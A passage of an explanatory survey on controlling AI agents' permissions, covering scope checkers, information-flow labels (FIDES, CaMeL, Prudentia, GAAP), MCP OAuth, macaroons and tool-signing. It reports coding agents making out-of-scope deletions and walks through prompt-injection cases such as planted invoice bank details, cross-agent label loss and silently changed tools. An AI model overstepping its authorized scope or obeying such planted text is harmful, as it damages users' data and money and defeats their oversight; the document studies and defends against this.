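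Finally, the three agents ran all 128 tasks again with the added limits, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the reference answer required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The agents had evidently made out-of-scope changes because they had not been told the limits.

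These results show how well complete and correct limits can work. The researchers took the limits from the answer key, but a real user would have to think of them beforehand. The researchers didn't test incomplete or incorrect limits.

### Obvious danger and unstated limits

A checker that blocks 89% of dangerous commands can still approve 54% of out-of-scope actions, because recognizing dangerous commands and recognizing out-of-scope actions are different tasks. A command that publishes private data is alarming no matter who asked for it. But deleting a colleague's old experiment files takes the same command as deleting the user's own, so whether the deletion is acceptable depends only on what the user wanted.

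Approving the second kind of action may not be the checker's mistake. Ji and colleagues considered their labels objective because each reference answer mechanically applied the limits in the request. The finding about the 132 actions casts doubt on that, because a checker can't apply a limit that nobody has mentioned. On this view, the high miss rates partly measure how well checkers guess unstated limits in the reference answers.

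But under Anthropic's own standard, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job," the agent picks the job with the most similar name, and the checker should block the cancellation. By that standard, the checker should also have blocked many of the deletions in AmPermBench. It would then have blocked many authorized deletions too, because the requests didn't show which deletions were authorized.

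An agent given such a request should ask whose files the user means. Yang and colleagues recommend clarifying questions when the scope is uncertain, though they didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask them. Auto mode, however, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for such questions. A team can avoid some of these questions by writing its usual limits in the project's standing instructions, which both the agent and Claude Code's checker read. For example, "Delete only files that belong to the person asking" would cover many later requests.

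### Predicting what the user would choose

Another approach is to learn a user's preferences from earlier decisions. Wu and colleagues had 205 participants train an imaginary assistant by saying whether it could always share a piece of data, never share it, or share or withhold it this time and ask again next time. The researchers used the "always" and "never" answers to build a model that predicts a person's other choices. It combines that person's earlier answers and background with the choices of people who answered similarly.

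The model was right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the user and 77.7% with one to four.

About 69% of the answers in the data were "always share", so a system that shared everything would have been right about 69% of the time. The full model's accuracy is clearly above that figure, and the accuracy of the model without any history is slightly below it. The model without history is still safer than sharing everything, because it refuses most of the requests that people would refuse.

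The 85.1% figure also leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers excluded every answer in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again. These choices probably depend most on circumstances. The remaining answers often allowed too much sharing. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model that predicted these choices perfectly would share unnecessary data just as often.

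The model shared 15.2% of the data that participants wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share. Wrongly sharing data is the more serious error, because a user can quickly supply a flight preference that the model withheld but can't take back a passport number that it shared.

A system could take this into account by comparing the risk of a mistake with the cost of a question. Let *r* be the probability that the user would refuse, *L* the harm from sharing against their wishes and *c* the cost of interrupting them. If the user would answer correctly, the system should share without asking only when

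*r* × *L* < *c*

Suppose that wrongly sharing someone's taste in films is five times as bad as interrupting them. The system can then share it without asking if the probability that they would refuse is below 20%. If wrongly sharing a passport number is 500 times as bad as an interruption, the probability has to be below 0.2%, and a model that is wrong in 5.6% of its confident predictions is unlikely to justify that much certainty. People sometimes answer prompts incorrectly, which makes asking less valuable than this calculation assumes, but 5.6% is so far above 0.2% that this makes little difference for a passport number.

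Accuracy also varied widely between people and between types of data. The model was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best, and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It perfectly predicted decisions about sharing hobbies, but was right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, mostly because it withheld details that people would have shared. Wu and colleagues suggest setting different confidence thresholds for different users and subjects, and leaving out the types of data on which people disagree most.

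### Reviewers that users can't see or turn off

People can supervise a checker only if they know it is making decisions. Michael and Roesner concluded that in the Claude chatbot, a model sometimes approves actions without telling the user, even under the "Needs approval" setting. When the chatbot created an email draft without asking, the browser's log showed that the product had marked the call as needing no approval. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request, but this is weaker evidence because a model can invent reasons for what it did. The log doesn't show what waived the prompt, and outsiders can't check because the product is closed.

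Codex and Claude Code disclose more about their reviewers. Codex's auto-review was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. Users could turn it off at any time, but it applied to every tool in the session, so they couldn't have it review shell commands while deciding on email actions themselves. Claude Code's auto mode is now on by default in most interactive sessions, but users can leave it with a keystroke. They can also print its full list of rules.

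Even when a checker's decisions are open to users, its false blocks are easier to find than its false approvals. Claude Code notifies the user of blocked actions and lists them on a page where the user can approve a retry. An out-of-scope action that the checker approved doesn't appear on that page, so the user may learn of it only from the damage. A record of each approved action and the part of the request that the checker took as permission would let users find these mistakes too.

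Users can also keep particular decisions for themselves. Anthropic applies "ask" and "deny" rules before a call reaches the checker, so a user who wants to approve every `git push` can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode.

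## Controlling data after it enters the context window

A user may let an agent read a file without wanting its contents shared. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, so each boundary the data crosses needs its own decision. Rules that check each call separately can miss leaks caused by a combination of calls. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's price agreements and edit its public website. It reads an agreement, then publishes a page that mentions a supplier's discount. The rules allowed both calls, but together they leaked a private figure. This can happen without an attack if the agent includes the discount as useful background.

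Information-flow control makes permission to send data depend on what the agent has read. The system labels data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the agent works, and compares them with the destination of each call. Information-flow control doesn't have to detect an attack, unlike software that screens text for planted instructions.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The integrity label marks it as untrusted if an attacker could have written it, and as trusted otherwise. A supplier's PDF, for example, can be both confidential and untrusted.

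When the agent derives a result *z* from data *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

trusted(*z*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary. It's hard to trace which parts of its input a model used, so FIDES assumes that any output could depend on the whole context window. It therefore gives the context window a label that combines the labels of everything in it.

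Software checks two rules before a call runs. The trusted-action rule allows the agent to make a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the context is trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows it to send data only to people on the data's list of readers. Costa and colleagues point out that the permitted-flow rule alone doesn't stop a planted instruction from redirecting the agent. The rule still limits the damage, because the data can't reach anyone outside the list.

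### Following the labels through one task

Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay a supplier, email the month's total to her accountant, Ben, and announce next month's payment dates on the company's website. FIDES normally treats a user's request as trusted and public. In this example, the trusted-action rule covers the payment, and the permitted-flow rule covers the email and the announcement.

| The agent reads | Who may read the context | Integrity | Pay the supplier | Email Ben | Post on the website |
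|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Trusted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A budget (readers: Ana, Ben; trusted) | Ana, Ben | Trusted | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplier's PDF (readers: Ana, Ben, the supplier; untrusted) | Ana, Ben | Untrusted | No | Yes | No |
| A salary note (reader: Ana; trusted) | Ana | Untrusted | No | No | No |

By the end, the agent can report only to Ana. The salary note is trusted, but reading it doesn't make the context trusted again. The agent can't send Ben the total, even though it contains nothing from that note, because the label covers the whole context. The order matters, since the agent could have announced the payment dates before opening the budget.

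The payment is harder to fix by reordering, because the agent has to read the invoice to find the amount. The email can only go to Ben, but text in the PDF could still have led the agent to report the wrong total.

A system can also combine the rules more loosely. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool to send data if either rule is satisfied, assuming that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is intentional. This would let the agent publish the supplier's discount if it had read only trusted documents, so it protects against attackers but not against the agent's own poor judgment about what to disclose.

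### How FIDES hides text from the planner

FIDES avoids many of these restrictions by keeping risky text out of the planner, the model that chooses the agent's calls. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or ask a quarantined model, which has no tools, to process the contents.

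For example, a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails and receives a variable that refers to them. It calls the quarantined model to summarize them, receives the summary as another variable, and passes that variable to the Slack tool. The planner never reads the emails, so an instruction in one of them can't make it choose a different recipient. The instruction could still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary.

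Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the text. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can check the email and answer "true" or "false". The planner may read that answer, because one bit leaves little room for a planted instruction. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

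Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in May 2025 with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules turned off, because the planner could open variables and continue as usual. With the rules on, it carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real injection.

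The rules reduced task completion even when there was no attack. The ordinary agent completed 75% of the office tasks and 99% of the banking tasks, while FIDES completed 59% and 53%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule prevents.

### How CaMeL plans before reading

CaMeL finishes its plan before reading any untrusted text, so that text can't change the plan. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports that CaMeL uses one model to turn the user's request into a program and a quarantined model to interpret the tools' results, which the planning model never sees. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy for each tool.

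The records matter because a correct plan can still use a harmful value. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. The agent follows the user's plan to read and pay the invoice, and the money goes to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by requiring the account number to come from a trusted source. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing it with a simpler language, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to guarantee where data will go.

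A fixed plan can't handle a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Older test results don't show this problem well, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need the agent to change its plan, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require a change of plan, and agents using defenses that depend on the initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of them. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, cite a 0% score for CaMeL on these tasks. They also found that CaMeL performed much worse with GPT-5.6-Sol than with the older GPT-5, so a newer model doesn't automatically solve the problem.

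### Summaries, memory and other agents

A summary should keep the combined label of everything it summarizes. Even then, it can lose the limits of an approval, such as when "Ana approved sending the report to Ben" becomes "the report is approved". Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence. They consider preserving these links when a model merges several sources an open problem.

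If the system clears the context window completely, the next task can start with a fresh label. But if the agent saved data in a file or uploaded it to an online service, the system must restore the restrictions when the agent reads that data again.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, applies this to an agent's memory. For example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the invoice with its labels and a short description that the planner wrote before any tool ran. Tuesday's planner receives only the description, so text in the invoice can't influence its plan. When the plan retrieves the invoice, SPA restores the labels and rejects a payment that would use the untrusted account number.

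Labels can also disappear when one agent sends a request to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026) constructed an attack that succeeds even though every agent runs CaMeL. Untrusted data leaves one agent as part of a request, and the next agent treats it as trusted input. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels so the receiving agent can tell them apart.

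In October 2026 tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but an attacker who knows about the gap left by running CaMeL separately could deliberately target it.

### How Prudentia plans around labels

The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it may open an untrusted email early in a task and then be blocked from finishing. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia gives the planner the label of its context and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. Ordinary software still enforces the rules, so the planner can't bypass them, though a bad plan can waste time.

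Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means treating it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential call. The user can endorse the email before the agent opens it instead of approving all ten calls separately. When the agent only needs to show the user something from an email, it can open the email without asking, because no consequential call will follow.

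Kolluri and colleagues published these AgentDojo results in February 2026. The agents used GPT-5, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed without human help | Tasks completed with unlimited help | Human decisions needed in completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks about every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Same agent with labels and rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
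| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many human decisions as FIDES and completed about as many tasks. But it used more computing, and in tests with GPT-4o it cost 1.9 to 2.5 times as much per task as FIDES.

The comparison also assumes that people make these decisions correctly, because the researchers counted every intervention in a successful task as an approval and expected a person to stop any harmful call. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests otherwise. Prudentia relies on such decisions less often, but each endorsement can permit more actions. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to the list and the user endorses the email without noticing, the agent can carry out that item without another prompt.

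### How GAAP remembers disclosures

The systems described so far mostly depend on someone deciding in advance who may read what. GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), by Stanley and colleagues, lets the user decide gradually. When the agent is about to send private data to a new recipient, GAAP asks the user for permission, for example to send the contents of `file2.txt` to a particular email address. It stores the answer and applies it whenever the agent tries to send the same item to the same recipient, even through a different tool. The grant is lasting but covers only one item and one recipient.

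GAAP also logs every disclosure the agent makes. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight, and in a later task the user asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, which the user may not realize. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log, labels the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number, and checks whether the friend may receive it. Annotations describe what each tool can return (a food-ordering tool might return the order but never the password), so that GAAP doesn't assume every service might return everything it has ever received.

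GAAP treats the model, the user's prompt and all documents as untrusted. Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6-Sol, and none leaked data. When they used a model to judge each call instead, five of the seven attacks succeeded on some tasks. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than an unprotected agent.

Remembering answers reduced the number of questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task over 100 tasks. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so answers were probably easier to reuse than they would be in everyday work. GAAP also cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent on two other benchmarks and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

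GAAP protects only confidentiality. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to delete a file or pay the wrong person, as long as this disclosed nothing the user hadn't allowed. GAAP also ties permission for a file to the file's path, so a user's answer today could apply to different contents next month.

### Cloudflare's proposal for permissions that only narrow

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a simpler approach, called the Trust Ratchet, that Cloudflare proposed in 2026. The system removes permissions from the whole task when a specified event occurs, such as reading a protected record, and never restores them during that task. It does this instead of following labels through each value.

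Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At first, the agent has permission to open support cases with the payment company. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the model and removes the agent's access to the payment company and its support service. The system releases the report only after the agent's software and the network controls have confirmed the new limits. The agent then reads a ledger entry containing a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case. It tries to comply, but it no longer has permission to open a case.

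The agent can still post its summary because the posting tool accepts only a status and some totals, not free text, and always posts to the same channel. If the agent needs a permission it has lost, someone has to authorize a new task. Any protected data passed to the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorized process removes them. Restored memory can also make a task start in the restricted state. The user can't lift the restrictions on the current task, even by approving a request out of fatigue.

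This is a company's design, and Silverlock doesn't measure how many attacks it stops or how much useful work it blocks. He acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through an output format that allows too much. He also leaves open how an agent should serve several people with different permissions. If the agent summarizes a discussion using a source that only Alice may read, and Bob then asks about it, the agent's answer may leak Alice's data. Restricting the agent to what both may read would make it less useful to Alice.

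### When labels block too much

Labels tend to spread until the agent can do very little. When Girrens and Wang turned on SPA's label checks, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. On a version with several requests in a row, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information.

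One possible remedy is to label an output only with the sources that influenced it. *GIF* (2026) estimates this influence with a score. A system that used such scores to allow or block calls would need a cutoff, and a weak but real influence could fall below it. *APPA* (2026) instead looks for safe ways to continue after a block. It recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64.2–91% of tasks completed.

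Even a well-designed system needs exceptions. For example, Ana's accountant has to receive the total, although it comes from confidential invoices. Besides endorsement, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes declassification, which releases particular confidential data. Someone has to authorize each endorsement and declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia and preferred to have the user approve each call, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

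*Agent libOS* (2026) makes each release of data just as specific, so that it works only once and only for a particular agent, destination and content. A model may block a release or refer it to someone else, but it can't authorize one.

All of these systems can give false assurance if the labels are wrong. Costa and colleagues labeled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but meant that no attack could come from a field labeled as trusted. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it might trust every file in a shared folder and forget that a supplier can edit one of them, or trust a colleague's email that quotes a stranger. The software would then let the attack through even though it applied its rules correctly. In GAAP, an annotation that wrongly marks a service as never returning passport numbers would have a similar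 effect.

### Why evidence can't grant permission

Labels help a system decide how much to rely on a document, but even a completely reliable document can only inform a decision, not authorize one. If text could grant permission, anyone who could add text to the agent's context could expand its authority.

Agents still need to follow some instructions they find while working. The AgentDyn tasks by Li and colleagues include helpful ones, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. An agent that ignored every outside instruction would fail these tasks. Logging in is reasonable if the user has asked the agent to buy something and allowed it to use the account, because that permission covers logging in.

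An invoice that says "our bank details have changed" is evidence that the supplier may have a new account, and it may well be true. But the supplier can't authorize Ana's agent to pay that account. Authorization has to come from Ana or through her company's procedure for changing payment details. A digital signature on the invoice would show who wrote it, but it wouldn't give the writer authority over Ana's money.

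Limiting an answer to true or false, as FIDES can, doesn't solve this problem either. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, where a "yes" leads to the release of confidential data. The system has to check whether the source is entitled to approve the release, however short the answer is.

A user can decide in advance to let the agent follow instructions in a document. For example, Ana could allow the agent to carry out whatever her manager puts on a shared task list, as long as each item only involves scheduling meetings or updating drafts. The list then determines which of these permitted actions the agent takes. If an item involves a payment, the agent has to ask Ana for permission.

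## Delegating, renewing and withdrawing access

Ana's agent can read her mailbox only if the mail provider accepts the agent's credential. The provider doesn't receive the labels and rules on Ana's side, and decides mainly from that credential. Ana therefore needs a credential that includes her limits, and a way to withdraw it.

### Access tokens and OAuth scopes

OAuth lets Ana give the agent access without giving it her password. With the password, the agent could do anything she can, and she could stop it only by changing the password. With OAuth, she logs in on the provider's page and agrees to a list of permissions. The provider then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request. Each permission is an OAuth scope, a label such as `files:read`. A scope specifies an operation but usually not a particular file or recipient, so it is much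 coarser than the limits Ana has in mind.

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends tokens that expire quickly, to limit the damage if one leaks. When a token expires, the agent's software can often use a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new one without involving Ana. A grant can therefore last for years even if each token lasts only an hour. For apps that can't keep a secret, such as most desktop apps, MCP requires the refresh token to change at every renewal, so that an old copy stops working.

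### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

The simplest way to connect an agent to a service is to pass it the user's own token. Red Hat, a software company, calls this impersonation. The agent gets all of the user's permissions, and the service's log shows only the user. If the agent passes the token to other agents, nobody can later tell which of them opened a file.

With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, much as it does with a separate Windows account, and receives only part of the user's authority. In Red Hat's demonstration, a policy engine calculates that part for each request:

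effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Bob may open Finance and Admin documents, and a summarizing agent may open Finance and Engineering documents. When the agent works for Bob, it can open only Finance and public documents, which make up two of the five documents in the demonstration. Bob can open three. Another agent may open documents from every department, but it can't open HR documents for Bob because he has no right to them.

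The same calculation applies when one agent calls another. Suppose Alice, who has access to Engineering and Finance, uses the summarizing agent, which asks a reviewing agent for a second opinion. The reviewing agent has access to Engineering and Admin, so the request is limited to Engineering. The token lists Alice and both agents, so the document service can trace the request back to her.

Limiting access by department is still coarse. An agent that summarizes one financial report for Bob could also read every other Finance document. Red Hat's method keeps agents within their users' rights, but restricting them to the task requires another mechanism.

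### Tracing a request through MCP

Suppose the invoice agent needs files from a storage company's MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, sets out the following steps:

1. The agent's software, which MCP calls the client, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with error 401. The reply should include the OAuth scope the client needs, here `files:read`, and it leads the client to the authorization server, which issues tokens.
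2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Its request specifies which MCP server the token is for.
3. The user logs in and agrees, and the browser brings a one-time code back to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who had intercepted the code couldn't use it.
5. The client includes the token in every request. Each time, the MCP server has to check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server.

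If the agent later tries to save a spreadsheet in the folder, its token isn't sufficient. The server should refuse with an error like this:

```
403 Forbidden
error="insufficient_scope"
scope="files:write"
```

The client then sends the user back to the authorization page and requests both `files:read` and `files:write`. If the user agrees, the client gets a new token and retries the call. MCP's term for this is step-up authorization. The user approves or refuses the request on the authorization server's page, so the agent can't use its own explanation as the permission prompt.

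In step-up authorization, the client requests new OAuth scopes together with those it has already requested, because it would otherwise lose access it still needs. Over a long period of work, the token's permissions therefore only grow. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet, by contrast, removes permissions as the agent reads sensitive data.

The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't specify which OAuth scope it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the basics, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It also recommends that servers ask for related permissions together to spare the user repeated prompts, which gives the agent some access before it needs it.

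Clients don't always support these steps. In a February 2026 forum post, *MCP step-up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user reported that the code editor Cursor offered no way to grant a missing permission during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is one complaint about an old version, but a client with this limitation gives developers a reason to request every permission at the start.

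### What MCP leaves to the tool

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the steps above apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from its local settings instead.

Even when a server uses the full process, checking the token on every request mostly confirms an earlier decision. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent calling `delete_production_database` with a token the user approved three hours earlier. The token is valid and includes `admin:write`, so the server allows the deletion. WorkOS says MCP has no standard way for the server to require proof that the user is still present.

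According to the July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can respond to a tool call by requesting confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this before running queries that would delete data. But the answer comes through the client, so the server has to trust that the client showed the question to a person.

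Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement access controls but doesn't specify the rules. In one of its examples, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the agent includes in later calls. Unlike the capability that Hardy wanted users to give the compiler, the identifier only names the basket and doesn't grant permission to use it. The tool should therefore check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket. Otherwise, a stranger who obtained the identifier could change Ana's basket.

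The MCP server may need access to another company's service. It must not pass on the token it received from the client, because that token is for the MCP server alone. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed? Authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that MCP doesn't specify how the server should authorize its requests to the other service. Some servers use a fixed key from their settings. If that key gives access to every customer's files, Ana's narrow token protects other customers' files only if the MCP server checks each request correctly.

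Remembered consent can fail at the same point. Suppose an MCP server uses one identity for all its clients when it contacts a storage company. Ana approves access for her agent, and the storage company records her consent in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers another client with the MCP server and sends Ana a link. When she opens it, the storage company skips the consent screen because the cookie identifies only the MCP server, which both clients use. The attacker gets access to her files. *Security Best Practices* requires such a server to get separate consent for each client before sending the user to the storage company.

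A token for one server doesn't limit what the agent does with another. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session.

### Credentials that can only be narrowed

Red Hat's policy engine has to calculate the permissions at every step. Another approach is to let an agent restrict its own credential before passing it on. Macaroons, a type of token that predates AI agents, work this way. The service creates a macaroon from an identifier and a secret key *k*, and anyone who holds it can add a condition:

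*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only read")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only October's invoices")

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code, and it is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The main agent holds *s*₀, adds the two conditions, and gives a sub-agent the macaroon's text and *s*₂. The sub-agent can calculate *s*₃ to add an expiry time. It can't remove the limit to October's invoices, because it would need *s*₁ and can't recover that from *s*₂. The service has *k*, so it can recalculate the chain and check every condition.

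The main agent can do all this without contacting the service, but it has to choose sensible conditions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions according to the meaning of the task and puts them in macaroons. They note that a model may make this selection. The cryptography prevents the sub-agent from widening its permissions, but it can't correct an initial selection that was too wide. The service also has to be able to check the conditions. For example, a mail provider can't limit access to "October's invoices" if it has no way to identify them.

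### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A narrow token can still leak if the agent holds it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with a GitHub token that reads a project description containing a planted instruction. The agent could publish private code or send the token to the attacker, who could keep using it after the session ended. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%.

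Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) gives the agent permission to request an operation but never the secret needed to perform it. A separate program, the custodian, stores the secret in encrypted form. Suppose the agent wants to email the total to Ana's accountant:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation *o*. It includes the recipient, a fingerprint of the message, an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may perform it.
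2. The custodian creates a random value *r*, which works once and expires within minutes, and sends it with *o* to Ana's device.
3. The device shows Ana the operation. If she approves, it signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H produces a fingerprint and ‖ joins the parts together. The label identifies the purpose of the signature.
4. In the same step, the device produces a key that lets the custodian unlock the stored secret.
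5. The custodian marks *r* as used, recalculates β from the operation it received, and checks Ana's signature. If the two match, it sends the email and returns only the result to the agent.

If a manipulated agent changes the recipient after Ana approves, *o* has a different fingerprint, so the signature check fails. If it submits the approval twice, the custodian rejects the used *r*. Someone who steals only the custodian's stored files can't read the secret without a key from Ana's device.

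SUDP doesn't require a prompt for every call. Ana can sign a single list of operations, or allow unlimited uses of an operation such as reading her inbox. The second option is a standing grant with an expiry date, and the custodian must keep the means to unlock the secret until that date.

Yu and colleagues proved that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they defined. The seventh, protecting the secret from an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. None of the ten alternatives they rated both kept the secret from the agent and fully tied each approval to one operation, though they chose the definitions themselves. The protocol adds less than a millisecond per call, not counting the time Ana needs to read the request. The proofs assume that her device shows the complete operation. The cryptography doesn't protect her if she approves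 a bad operation without reading it, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

### When an approved tool changes

All these credentials can stay the same while the tool that uses them changes. For example, a 2025 flaw in Cursor let someone change an MCP configuration after the user had approved it, and Cursor would use the new version without asking again. The configuration can include the command that starts a tool's server, so in a shared project, someone could replace a harmless command the user had approved with a malicious one. *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click setup to show the full command before first running it, but the user's approval is useful only if it covers no other command.

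Changes on a remote server are harder to notice. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that downloads wallpaper. Weeks after the user approves it, its provider changes the code so that it also searches the Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the client doesn't prompt the user to approve it again.

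Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) as an addition to MCP. The provider signs each tool's definition, which includes its description, input format, permissions and version number. The client rejects the definition if the signature doesn't match the provider's key. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version number and a fingerprint of the definition. It compares later definitions with this record and asks the user to approve the tool again if the version is newer or if the content has changed under the same version number. A company can decide whether to allow, warn about or block older versions.

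But the wallpaper tool could get past these checks, because its provider can sign the original definition honestly and then change only the code on its server. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a fingerprint of the server's interface, which covers the requests it accepts and the responses it gives. That would catch a new type of request, but not a server that secretly does something else with existing requests. Confining the tool to the folders and addresses it needs would protect against this better than a signature.

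ETDI also asks the user about every new version, and frequent questions about corrected spelling mistakes would teach people to click through them. It would be better to ask only when a change could affect what the user agreed to:

| Change | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A new command or program for a local server | Ask again and show the old and new commands |
| A new permission, type of data or recipient | Ask again about the addition |
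| A new owner or signing key | Ask again, even if the tool looks the same |
| A broader meaning for an existing OAuth scope | Treat it as a new permission |
| New wording in the description | Hold the change for review, because the model reads the description |
| Fewer permissions, with no other change | Accept it and record the new version |

Software can detect most of these changes by comparing definitions, but it may miss the broader OAuth scope because the scope's label can stay the same. *Security Best Practices* warns servers against silently changing what a scope means, but the client has to rely on them to follow that advice.

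### One purchase shared by two agents

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two sub-agents and allows each to buy one item, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Macaroons don't prevent this, because each sub-agent's copy can carry the condition "at most one item", and neither copy shows what the other sub-agent has bought.

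The agents need a shared record, and even that isn't enough if they check it first and update it later. Both could find that one item remains, and both could then buy it. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step, known as an atomic reservation. It accepts a reservation only if

bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit

With a limit of one, the purchase could go like this:

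| Event | Reserved | Bought |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent A reserves one item under the identifier `order-71` | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B tries to reserve one; 0 + 1 + 1 exceeds the limit, so the system refuses | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A sends the order, but the shop's reply never arrives | 1 | Unknown |
| Agent A sends `order-71` again; the shop recognizes it and doesn't create a second order | 1 | Unknown |
| The shop confirms that the original order succeeded | 0 | 1 |

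The reservation stops Agent B, and the identifier stops Agent A from buying the item twice. This works only if the shop can detect duplicates and the identifier stays the same across attempts. MCP's own request number can't serve this purpose because, under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses the connection before the reply arrives must resend the call with a new number. The shop's tool therefore needs a separate field for the order identifier.

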